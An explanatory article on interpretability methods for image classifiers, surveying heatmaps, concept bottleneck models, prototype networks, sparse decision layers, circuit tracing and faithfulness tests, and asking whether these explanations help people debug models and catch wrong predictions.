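# Whether explanations of image-classification errors help people debug and oversee vision models

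## What explanations of image classifiers are and what they are meant to do

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "husky" or "wolf". It learns to do this from labelled example pictures, and nobody writes down the rules it follows. An explanation of a classifier describes, in pictures, numbers or words, what its predictions depend on. Engineers want explanations so that they can find and fix faults. People who work with the predictions, such as doctors, want them so that they can notice when a prediction is wrong.

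In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier, which labeled a photograph of a husky in snow "wolf". Their explanation method marked the snow as the basis of the wrong answer. Someone who sees this photograph and its label may ask whether the prediction is wrong, why it is wrong, and what should change in the model.

A dog owner can answer the first question without help, but for a chest X-ray, only a specialist may be able to. The answer to the second is the snow, which appeared with wolves in the training pictures. Snow is a shortcut, a signal that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Answering the third question requires knowing the cause, choosing a remedy and checking that it works. For an error involving the class "maracas" and a pattern of red tips, *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers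 for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) suggests adding training pictures of maracas without red tips.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides the calculation that follows into two parts. A feature extractor, *f*, turns the pixels, *x*, into a list of numbers called features, each measuring how strongly the image shows a pattern the network learned in training. A classifier head, *g*, turns the features into one score per class, *g*(*f*(*x*)), and the class with the highest score becomes the prediction.

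The head is often a weighted sum of the features. In an invented example, a network has only three features, and the husky photograph scores 3 for "snow", 2 for "pointed muzzle" and 1 for "curled tail". If the class "wolf" gives these features the weights 0.9, 0.5 and −0.2, its score is 2.7 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 3.5. If "husky" gives them the weights 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, its score is 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 2.1, so the network labels the photograph "wolf". Without the snow feature, the scores would be 0.8 for "wolf" and 1.8 for "husky", and the label would be correct.

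Anyone could debug a classifier like that by hand. Real classifiers are harder to debug for two reasons. First, their features have no names, so a person has to guess what "feature 1,407" measures by looking at the images that raise its value. Second, they have far too many features to check by hand. The standard network that Wong and colleagues studied has 2,048 features feeding each of 1,000 classes, or about two million weights in the last layer alone.

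### Forms of explanation

The most common form of explanation is the heatmap, which marks the regions of an image that a method scores as important. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with a random selection of patches greyed out, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits a small weighted sum that predicts the score from which patches are present. The fit counts the copies closest to the original most heavily, and LIME displays the patches with the largest positive weights. On the husky photograph, those patches are snow. Grad-CAM, another widely used method, uses signals inside the network instead of altered copies.

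A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output, but not what about those parts mattered. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that no selection of patches could explain a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", since the tone covers the whole image. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two heatmaps of the same dog photograph, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same. Rudin objects to publishing heatmaps for the correct class only, because readers then never find out that the wrong classes would have produced the same picture.

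An explanation can also consist of training examples. Influence functions, which Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, estimate how much each training example contributed to a prediction. For the husky, they might identify images of wolves in snow. They might also identify a husky mislabelled "wolf", in which case the fault lies in the data, where an engineer can correct it.

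A prototype is a stored piece of a training image that the model compares with parts of a new image. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) sum up the resulting explanation as "this looks like that". For example, a model called ProtoPNet might match the beak in a new photograph to a beak stored from a training picture of the same species, and count the match as evidence for that species.

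Concept-based explanations use words instead of pictures. A concept bottleneck model first scores named properties, such as "striped chest", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. A person who disagrees with a prediction can check the scores for a property the model scored wrongly.

Written reasons are the explanations closest to ordinary speech. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that writes a sentence to justify each predicted class. For one photograph labelled "western grebe", the sentence cited the bird's long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eye. The paper distinguishes introspection, which describes how the model reached its output, from justification, which describes how the visible evidence fits that output. The system provides justification. Its sentence generator receives the image and the predicted class,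 and was trained on sentences in which people described birds. If the classifier wrongly predicts "western grebe", the generator's task is still to write a sentence that suits a western grebe.

### Post hoc explanations and interpretable-by-design models

LIME, Grad-CAM and influence functions are post hoc methods, which explain a trained model that was not designed to be interpretable. ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models are interpretable by design, which means that they calculate their predictions from the parts they show as explanations. The same form of explanation can belong to either group. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compares heatmaps from Grad-CAM with heatmaps from BagNet, a model that makes a heatmap for every class and predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest total. BagNet's heatmaps are therefore a step in calculating its prediction.

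Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell when. According to Rudin, a model that supplies its own explanation avoids this problem and is often just as accurate. Post hoc methods still have a practical advantage, because engineers can apply many of them to an existing model, including the most accurate one available.

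The argument establishes less for images than it may seem to. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs to be verified like any other. For example, a prototype model does use the match between two beaks, but it computes that match between two lists of numbers, and Elhadri and colleagues note that the display doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced it. People therefore have to guess which it was.

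### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually caused the prediction, and plausible if it looks reasonable to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg made this distinction in a paper about language models, and writers on image models have adopted it.

In the husky example, if we know that the classifier relied on the snow, a heatmap that covers the snow is faithful. It is also implausible, because snow is not part of a wolf. A heatmap that covers the muzzle and ears looks plausible but is unfaithful. Anyone who judges the two by eye will prefer the second and reject the one that reveals the classifier's fault. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) therefore observes that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" evaluates the classifier rather than the explanation.

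This mistake is common. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that introduced new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that reported any quantitative evaluation, 68 scored their method on plausibility, typically by measuring how much its explanations overlapped with regions that people had marked. Faithfulness is harder to score because no one has a record of the model's true reasons to compare against. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation simple enough to read will be completely faithful, and suggest that researchers ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task.

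Either side of this distinction can lead to false confidence. An unfaithful explanation may look right, as when a heatmap highlights a wolf's muzzle. An engineer who sees it may conclude that the classifier recognises wolves by their anatomy, and so leave in place the shortcut the model actually uses.

A faithful explanation may also make a wrong answer persuasive. Suppose a classifier labels a bird "western grebe" and marks its red eye, which did raise the score, but the bird belongs to another species with red eyes. A viewer who does not know birds may be more likely to accept the label after seeing the eye marked. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) distinguish unfaithful explanations from faithful but misleading ones in language models that write out reasons for their own answers. Researchers can detect an unfaithful heatmap by testing it against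 the model, without human participants, but those tests would not flag the red-eye explanation because it is faithful.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* calls any plausible explanation of a wrong prediction "misleading", and proves a limit on what explanations can achieve while such cases are as common as plausible explanations of right predictions. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a classifier is right on 80% of images, and a person working alone is right on 70%, whether or not the classifier is right. If convincing explanations lead the person to accept 90% of predictions, right and wrong alike, the pair is right on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 70% = 79% of images. As long as the person accepts right and wrong predictions at the same rate, the pair cannot beat the classifier's own 80%. If the person instead accepts 95% of the right predictions and only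 half of the wrong ones, accepted right answers make up 76% of images. The person rejects the prediction on another 14% of images and gets 70% of those right, which adds 9.8 points, for a total of 85.8%. The whole gain comes from the difference between the two acceptance rates, so explanations help in this setting only if they are less convincing when the classifier is wrong.

### Debugging, oversight and how studies measure them

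Debugging means finding the cause of a model's errors and repairing it. Oversight means deciding whether to accept a single prediction, or whether a model is fit to use, which Ribeiro and colleagues call "trusting a prediction" and "trusting a model". An engineer who is debugging usually has the correct labels, can inspect thousands of images and can retrain the model, whereas a doctor with one scan has none of these advantages and consults the model because they don't know the right answer.

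The same explanation can be useful to an engineer but unhelpful to someone deciding about a single photograph. If a heatmap shows that a classifier relied on snow to label an animal a wolf, the engineer learns what to fix. The person deciding about the photograph learns that the classifier had a poor reason, but the animal may still be a wolf, and someone who rejects every prediction made for a poor reason will also reject correct ones. Idahl and colleagues describe such faults as "right for the wrong reasons". Measuring accuracy doesn't reveal them when the test pictures contain the same shortcut as the training pictures.

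Experiments on explanations use four main measures.

| Measure | What participants do | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on right and on wrong predictions | Accept or reject predictions, or pick the correct one from several | Whether the explanation was faithful, and what caused the errors |
| Finding a known fault | Name the defect, choose the sound model of two, or propose a repair | Whether they would find a fault that nobody had planted |
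| Predicting the model's output | Say what the model will answer, correct or not | Whether they can tell that the answer is wrong |
| Stated trust | Rate their confidence in the model or their liking for the explanation | Whether any decision improved |

For the first measure, researchers have to report results for correct and incorrect predictions separately. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a participant who accepts every prediction scores 80% but catches no errors. Kim and colleagues use two tasks to detect this overreliance. In one, participants see a single prediction with its explanation and state how confident they are that it is correct. In the other, they see four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation but with the class names hidden, and pick the correct one. The second task is harder to pass by agreeing with whatever is shown.

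Success on these tasks does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model by highlighting random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that come with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although none of the highlights reflect what the model used. Such a system would help people oversee the model but would not help an engineer debug it.

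Finding a known fault comes closest to debugging. Researchers plant a defect, so they know the right diagnosis, and test whether participants with explanations reach it more often than participants without. Idahl and colleagues also call for measuring how long the search takes, which experimenters tend not to do. A fault may appear in only a few images out of every hundred, so a study that gives participants exactly those images spares them much of the search.

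Researchers use the term simulatability for a person's ability to predict a model's output, including its errors, and they treat it as a test of whether the person understands the model. This understanding should help with debugging, but someone who can predict that a classifier will label any dog in snow "wolf" still has to recognize the dog to know that the label is wrong.

Stated trust is the easiest measure to collect and the weakest. Trust is useful when it rises for correct predictions and falls for wrong ones, but an average trust rating can rise even if trust doesn't follow this pattern. Rudin's identical heatmaps would look just as reassuring if the model were always wrong. Participants also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that people who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need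 the explanation.

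## How an interpretable model lets an error be traced to its cause

Tracing an error means working backwards from a wrong prediction to the part of the calculation that went wrong. In an ordinary image classifier this soon becomes impractical, because thousands of unnamed features contribute to every class score. Concept bottleneck models, prototype networks and sparse decision layers shorten the search. All three still process the pixels with a large neural network, but end in a small calculation whose inputs a person can look at.

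### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the prediction as *y* = *f*(*g*(*x*)). The network *g* turns the image *x* into scores for named concepts, and *f* calculates the class from those scores. (Wan and colleagues use the same two letters the other way round.)

Their bird model scored 112 properties, such as wing colour and beak shape, and used those scores to choose among 200 species. Its *f* was a weighted sum of the scores for each species, so anyone can see how much a property counted for or against a species.

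Here is an invented example. A photograph shows a Savannah sparrow, which the model has to tell apart from the similar Le Conte's sparrow. Suppose that the two species' weighted sums differ in only two concepts, a striped chest and a warm-coloured eyebrow. Subtracting one sum from the other gives:

score for Savannah over Le Conte's = 3 × striped chest − 2 × warm eyebrow

The model scores each concept from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), then multiplies the striped-chest score by 3 and subtracts twice the warm-eyebrow score. A positive result means Savannah sparrow and a negative one means Le Conte's sparrow. In this case, the model scores the striped chest at only 0.1 and the warm eyebrow at 0.6, so the result is 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9, which gives the wrong species. Someone who sees a clearly striped chest in the photograph can change that score to 1. The result becomes 3 − 1.2 = +1.8, which gives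 the right species. The error therefore came from how the model detected the chest, not from the weights.

The person has to compare each concept score with the photograph to find the cause, because an edit that corrects the label doesn't prove that the edited score was wrong. Setting the warm eyebrow to 0 would also have produced the right species, with a score of +0.3. But if the bird does have a fairly warm eyebrow, that edit replaces a reasonable value with a wrong one and gets the right answer by accident.

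Koh and colleagues call such an edit an intervention. It changes a value inside the model and shows how the model responds, which may not match cause and effect in the world. In their example, a model might use swelling as evidence of arthritis, so correcting a wrong swelling score could improve its prediction even if swelling does not cause arthritis.

If every concept score matches the photograph and the predicted species is still wrong, the fault must be in the weights or in the list of concepts, which may lack the property that separates the two birds. If a concept score is wrong, the error can be traced only as far as that score, because the concept detector *g* is an ordinary neural network and nothing in the design shows why it gave the striped chest 0.1. To find the cause, an engineer would have to collect other photographs in which *g* missed a striped chest and look for something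 they share, such as deep shade.

The way the concepts were labelled can also mislead a person checking the model's concept scores. Koh and colleagues found the bird labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled "black wings". A sparrow photographed from behind can therefore be labelled "striped chest" although its chest is not visible. A model trained on such labels may learn to score the chest from other signs of the species, and a person then cannot check that score against the picture.

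Koh and colleagues' second model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and used a small three-layer network as *f* instead of a weighted sum. No single weight in that network shows what a bone spur contributes to the grade, so a radiologist would have to change the bone-spur score and see how the grade changes.

The two parts can be trained in three ways, and the choice affects what a correction means. In independent training, *f* learns from the true concept labels, which are 0 or 1. In sequential training, *f* learns from the outputs of *g*, including their errors. In joint training, both parts learn together, and the concept scores can shift in ways that help predict the class. For birds, the sequential and joint versions pass *f* raw scores, not converted to the 0-to-1 scale, so whoever corrects a concept must also decide which raw score counts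 as "present".

On the bird photographs, the jointly trained model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 24.0% for the independently trained model and 24.3% for the sequentially trained one. A standard network without concepts was wrong 17.5% of the time. The joint model also got slightly fewer of the bird concepts wrong, 3.1% compared with 3.4% for the other two concept models. On the knee X-rays, all three concept models did at least as well as the standard network.

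Even accurate concept scores can contain information beyond the concepts they are named for. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage, in which the final step relies on this extra information, so replacing a wrong score with the true value may not have the expected effect. An early audit, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

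### Prototype networks

A prototype network replaces the named concepts with stored pieces of training images. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, set out how ProtoPNet and its descendants calculate a prediction. A neural network first turns the image into a grid of patches, each described by a list of numbers. The model then compares each prototype with every patch and keeps only the greatest similarity:

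similarity of prototype *j* = the maximum, over all patches, of sim(prototype *j*, patch)

The score for a class is a weighted sum of these similarities, and a last step converts the scores into probabilities. The original ProtoPNet had ten prototypes for each of 200 classes, so each prediction used 2,000 similarities.

Because the model keeps the maximum, a person can also identify the patch that produced it. Each term in the weighted sum therefore comes with a pair of pictures, one of the prototype and one of the patch that matched it best. To trace an error, a person sorts the terms for the wrong class by size and looks at the pairs for the largest terms. Suppose a prototype network also took the Savannah sparrow for a Le Conte's sparrow, because a Le Conte's prototype contained a grass stem and the new photograph had grass in it. Both pictures in that pair would show grass instead of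 the feathers the person expected.

An error is easiest to trace when each prototype can count only for its own class. Otherwise a bird may gain points as a Le Conte's sparrow because it does *not* resemble another species, and no pair of similar patches can illustrate that. Donnelly and colleagues impose this restriction in their method. With the original ProtoPNet's numbers of prototypes and classes, it would cut the final-layer weights from 400,000 to 2,000.

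A prototype is harder to correct than a concept. Someone who sees that a chest is striped can enter a 1 for that concept, but no one can say that the similarity between two patches should be 0.3 rather than the 0.8 the model calculated. A person can only judge that the match is unreasonable and ask for a model without that prototype. Donnelly and colleagues write that users can easily identify flaws in a ProtoPNet but cannot easily fix them, since the usual remedy is retraining, which is slow and may not work. Setting the unwanted prototypes' weights to zero is quick, but in their tests accuracy fell as they removed more prototypes this way.

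### Sparse decision layers

Concept and prototype models need special training from the start. Wong and colleagues instead take a trained network, leave its features as they are and refit only the final layer, so that each class depends on a few features. They do this with the elastic net, a standard method from statistics. For a single numerical output, it chooses the weights *β* and a constant *β*₀ that minimise

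(1/2*N*) ‖*X*ᵀ*β* + *β*₀ − *y*‖² + *λ* [ ½(1 − *α*) ‖*β*‖² + *α* ‖*β*‖₁ ]

Here *X* holds the features of *N* training images and *y* holds the correct answers, so the first term measures how poorly the weighted sum of features fits them. The bracketed term is a penalty on the weights that combines the sum of their squares, ‖*β*‖², with the sum of their absolute values, ‖*β*‖₁. *α* sets the proportions of the two, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Classifiers use a version of this objective adapted to class probabilities.

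The absolute values push weights to exactly zero. Reducing a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers their sum by 0.1, just as reducing it from 1.1 to 1.0 does, so a weight that does little for the fit is reduced all the way to zero. The sum of squares, however, falls by 0.21 when a weight goes from 1.1 to 1.0 but only by 0.01 when it goes from 0.1 to 0, so squares alone would leave many small weights in place. The mixture includes them to stabilise the result and keep strongly correlated features together.

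Wong and colleagues solved this problem for a series of values of *λ*, producing final layers that ranged from empty to dense. For ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they found that about 20 features per class were enough for an accurate layer, whereas an ordinary final layer uses all 2,048. For their experiments they chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. In a standard network this lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%.

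The largest weights of an ordinary dense layer give a poor account of its predictions, because the layer spreads its evidence across many features. Wong and colleagues tested this by measuring the accuracy of the dense and sparse layers with only the ten largest weights per class, and then with those ten removed and all the others kept. The dense layer's accuracy dropped to 58.5% with only its top ten features, and it still reached 55.2% without them. The sparse layer kept 69.8% accuracy with its top ten and only 10.8% without them.

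The features still have no names, so Wong and colleagues visualised them using LIME patches and feature visualisation, which generates an image that maximises a chosen feature. These images are often hard to make out in ordinary networks. For their experiments on whether people could predict the model's choices and recognise the causes of its errors, they therefore used a network trained to withstand deliberately altered images, since such networks tend to give clearer pictures. With its sparse layer, this network averaged 39 features per class and classified 57.7% of test images correctly, well below the standard network.

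### What people saw in the sparse layer

The first experiment tested whether people could predict the model's choice. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw pictures of five features that the model used for a class, along with the features' weights but not the class name. They then picked which of three photographs best matched the features. An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the hidden class. Answers were correct 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense layer. Guessing would give 33%. Each answer combined the votes of five people, weighted by their stated confidence, so a single worker may have done worse.

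Hiding the class name kept participants from just looking for the best picture of a quill, for example. The photograph the model scored highest often belonged to another class, and in those cases participants still identified it 57% of the time with the sparse layer and 31% with the dense one. They saw only five features, which cover a much larger share of a sparse layer than of a dense one. The result supports the claim that sparse layers are easier to describe briefly, but it doesn't show what people could learn from a dense layer with more time.

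In another experiment, participants looked for shortcuts, this time in a standard network. They saw six photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described any pattern they noticed and said whether it belonged to the objects or to their surroundings. They could identify a pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer. The patterns included a chain-link fence for "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When Wong and colleagues edited fences and water into photographs of other things, the network changed its answers to "ballplayer" and "snorkel". This step matters because the feature may not respond to the pattern that people notice in six photographs.

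The experiment on errors is the closest of the three to tracing. For each wrong prediction, Wong and colleagues calculated how much more each feature added to the wrong class than to the right one:

(weight for wrong class − weight for right class) × value of the feature

They set the feature with the largest result to zero. This one change corrected over 30% of the sparse layer's errors in their main analysis, and 26%, or 5,673 images, in the network they used with people.

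Participants then saw 1,330 of these images, chosen at random, without any class names. Each image appeared beside pictures of two features. One favoured the right class, and the other was either the feature responsible for the error or a random substitute. Participants said the responsible feature was present in 71% of the images, against 17% for the random one. In 60% of the images, they thought the responsible feature matched better than the feature for the right class. Many of these errors therefore had a visible cause, such as the red tips that led to a mistake about maracas.

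The 71% applies only to errors that a single change could correct. Those made up 26% of this network's errors, so people recognised the responsible feature in roughly 18% of all errors. In the rest, either several features were involved or nobody could recognise the single feature responsible. As the sparrow's eyebrow showed, removing a feature can correct the label even when the mistake began elsewhere.

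Finding the feature also requires the true label, because the calculation subtracts the contribution to the right class. A doctor looking at a new scan does not have that label, and seeing the pattern could even make the wrong prediction more convincing, as with the red eye in the earlier western grebe example.

None of these experiments asked participants to choose a remedy, retrain a network or check whether errors became rarer. The experiments also do not show whether zeroing a feature causes errors on other images, because Wong and colleagues counted only the wrong predictions that it corrected. There is reason to expect such errors, because the 1,000 classes use 20 features each but share only 2,048, so the average feature serves about ten classes.

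In the earlier invented example, removing the network's snow feature corrected its label for the husky photograph, but the same change can cause new errors. A photograph of a wolf in the snow might score 3 for "snow", 2 for "pointed muzzle" and 0.5 for "curled tail". The original network correctly labels it a wolf, with scores of 3.6 for "wolf" and 1.7 for "husky". Without the snow feature, those scores fall to 0.9 and 1.4, and the network labels the wolf a husky.

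Shared features can still help an engineer find likely errors. Wong and colleagues found that the more features two classes shared in the sparse layer, the more often the model confused them. "Pier" and "suspension bridge" were one such pair, with confusion rates of 16% in one direction and 24% in the other. An engineer can list the features the two classes share and check that short set of patterns without starting from a particular photograph.

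### Tracing errors inside trained networks

A sparse layer may show that a feature for red tips caused an error, but not how the network computed that feature. Methods published in 2026 probe deeper into networks that were not designed to be interpretable, and two of them trace a prediction back through the layers.

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) draw an interlayer concept graph, whose points are concepts and whose lines show how strongly a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. To find the concepts, they collect the lists of numbers that a layer produces for different places in many images, cluster similar lists, and treat the centre of each cluster as a concept. For a new image, they describe each list as a weighted sum of a few concepts. To measure the contributions, they gradually raise the earlier layer's concepts from zero to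 full strength and add up the effect of each one on the later concept. Each point also shows the parts of the image that gave rise to it.

The main example is a photograph of a tiger cat that a network labelled "boxer", a breed of dog. The graph has two main routes. One starts in the lower half of the picture and runs through concepts such as striped legs and a striped cat face to "tiger cat". The other starts in the upper half and runs through dog-like concepts to "boxer". The graph shows an engineer which part of the picture to examine and at which layer the dog-like concepts appeared, whereas a heatmap for "boxer" would show only the location in the picture.

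Kim, Han and Kwak tested the lines of the graph on 100 ImageNet photographs by removing earlier concepts in order of their calculated importance. The later concept weakened fastest when the order came from the calculation they adopted, so the lines carry information about influence. But the concepts only roughly approximate the original numbers. Depending on the layer, the part that the concepts failed to reproduce had between 37% and 69% of the original's length. That remainder could contain something that matters for an error. The diagnosis of the tiger cat is a qualitative illustration, and they do not claim to have identified causes in a formal sense.

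Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, work with vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and alternate between exchanging information among the patches and processing each patch separately. They train a replacement for the second step that reproduces its outputs from a small number of active concepts, and they use it to derive two kinds of concept circuit. A global circuit comes from the learned weights and shows which concepts tend to feed into which others across images. An instance circuit shows the connections for a single image. To build one, they multiply the strength of each active concept by the sensitivity of later concepts to it, then drop the weak connections. For a photograph of a school bus, the circuit runs from colours and textures through wheels and windows to "school bus".

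The global circuit can reveal shortcuts before anyone has noticed an error. Chen and colleagues looked for concepts that were strongly connected to a class but rarely appeared with it in a broad set of images. They found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which earlier researchers had reported. To check that the circuits reflect what the network uses, they neutralised the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 60% to 22% in CLIP, a widely used model trained on images with captions, while neutralising random concepts did not lower it. The effect was much smaller in another network, DINO, where accuracy fell from 76% to 62%.

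Chen and colleagues also measured a side effect of the kind that Wong and colleagues left as an open question. A classifier built on CLIP had learned to recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them, and identified only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land. Neutralising the background concepts raised this to 71%, but lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. They report no figures for birds photographed on water, where removing the background could reduce accuracy more because the water had helped the classifier identify waterbirds. They also note that their circuits reflect the exchange of information among patches only indirectly.

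Abductive and contrastive explanations identify which concepts, rather than which layers, are enough to keep or change a prediction. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines an abductive explanation as a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any concept from it would stop it from having this effect.

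In the sparrow example, the warm eyebrow alone can keep or change the label. Keeping it and erasing the striped chest gives −1.2, so the model still answers "Le Conte's". Erasing the eyebrow gives +0.3, so the answer changes. But the model's actual mistake was missing the striped chest. These explanations show what would keep or change the label, and a person still has to compare the concepts with the picture to find which is wrong.

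The concepts come from CLIP, which represents words and pictures in the same numerical form. Canizales and colleagues translate one internal layer of the network under study into that form, erase the chosen concepts, translate the result back and run the rest of the network to get a prediction. With 150 to 300 concepts, there are too many combinations to test. The method therefore assumes that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the network's original answer, so each set can be checked with a single run.

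The most useful step for debugging in Canizales and colleagues' method is to pool the explanations for a group of similar errors, such as all the trucks that a network failed to recognise. In most of the groups they studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image. An engineer could read that many, and a pattern that recurs across a group is a better candidate for repair than one found in a single photograph.

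The explanations an engineer sees may depend on the tool as well as on the network. For correctly recognised cars, the same search procedure found an average of about 1,600, 167 or 56 contrastive explanations per image, depending on how it erased the concepts. For satellite pictures of water that CLIP labelled "forest", a frequent explanation combined fog, rat and duck. This could reflect a strange association in the model or a poor match between its internal numbers and the words. Canizales and colleagues raise the possibility of such a mismatch in another network, whose explanations were the least plausible of those they examined.

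None of the three papers reports an experiment with human participants in its main text. Kim, Han and Kwak interpret their own graphs, and Chen and colleagues list the need for human inspection of the concepts as a limitation. Canizales and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judge which concepts were relevant to a class. No result yet shows whether an engineer using one of these tools would diagnose an error correctly, or faster than by comparing the misclassified images side by side.

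## Whether the reasons shown are the reasons the model used

A heatmap, concept score or prototype can help people trace an error only if the model used what the explanation shows. Researchers can check this without human participants by changing the model or the image in a known way and seeing whether the explanation changes as it should. They can also prove mathematically what a type of explanation can reveal.

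### Randomisation tests of heatmaps

A heatmap that describes what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests this in two ways. The first test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output towards the image, and compares each new heatmap with the original. The second trains a fresh copy of the network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. The copy can memorise its training pictures but only guesses on new ones, because its labels are unrelated to what the pictures show.

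The simplest heatmaps show gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. These heatmaps and those from Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals and gives cleaner pictures, produced almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Edges often follow the object, so such a heatmap looks plausible. An engineer who used one on the husky classifier could see an outlined dog whether or not the network relied on the snow.

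Integrated Gradients adds up gradients while a blank image gradually turns into the real one. In its heatmaps, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, lost their relation to the original almost at once. Someone looking at a heatmap that shows only strength would miss this change.

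Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the test is flawed because its result depends partly on the images used. If an image contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so its heatmap can legitimately match the trained network's. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the espresso. Guided Backprop marked both halves for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one, so its heatmaps do depend on the model. They still accept that a method is useless for debugging if its output does not depend on the model.

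Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that pure noise gets an excellent score in the randomisation test, because two random pictures have nothing in common. They also show that a faithful heatmap should partly survive the test. If the early layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should stay blank in the heatmap even after the later layers are randomised. When they instead blurred parts of the image and compared the drop in the class score with the heatmap, Guided Backprop did much better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had ranked below them in the randomisation test.

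Blurring tests have weaknesses too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that their results depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the tester tracks the predicted class or the true one. The randomisation test is still used. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies it, but leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. A heatmap that never changes, on any task, should be rejected, but one that does change may still be wrong about what the network used. Other researchers therefore plant shortcuts and check whether heatmaps highlight them.

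### A limit on what heatmaps can establish

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues ask whether a user can infer from an explanation how the model's output would change if part of the input changed. For example, a user might want to know whether the score for a disease would change if a watermark on the X-ray became lighter.

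Their theorem concerns methods that give each feature a number, its attribution, by comparing the image with a baseline, such as a black image or a set of training images. It covers every method with two properties, including Integrated Gradients and the widely used SHAP:

- A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the model's score for the image minus its average score for the baseline.
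- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, a condition that ordinary neural networks meet.

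Suppose the user wants to decide between two behaviours, such as "the score ignores the watermark" and "the score rises with the watermark". Specificity is the user's chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that if the user relies only on the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

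Flipping a coin already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the attribution guarantees nothing better than guessing.

For example, suppose four models score an X-ray using only the brightness of a watermark, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The brightness in this X-ray is 0.8, and the baseline is black. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the model's score at 0.8 minus its score at 0.

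| Model | Score at 0 (baseline) | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 (this X-ray) | Score at 0.9 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

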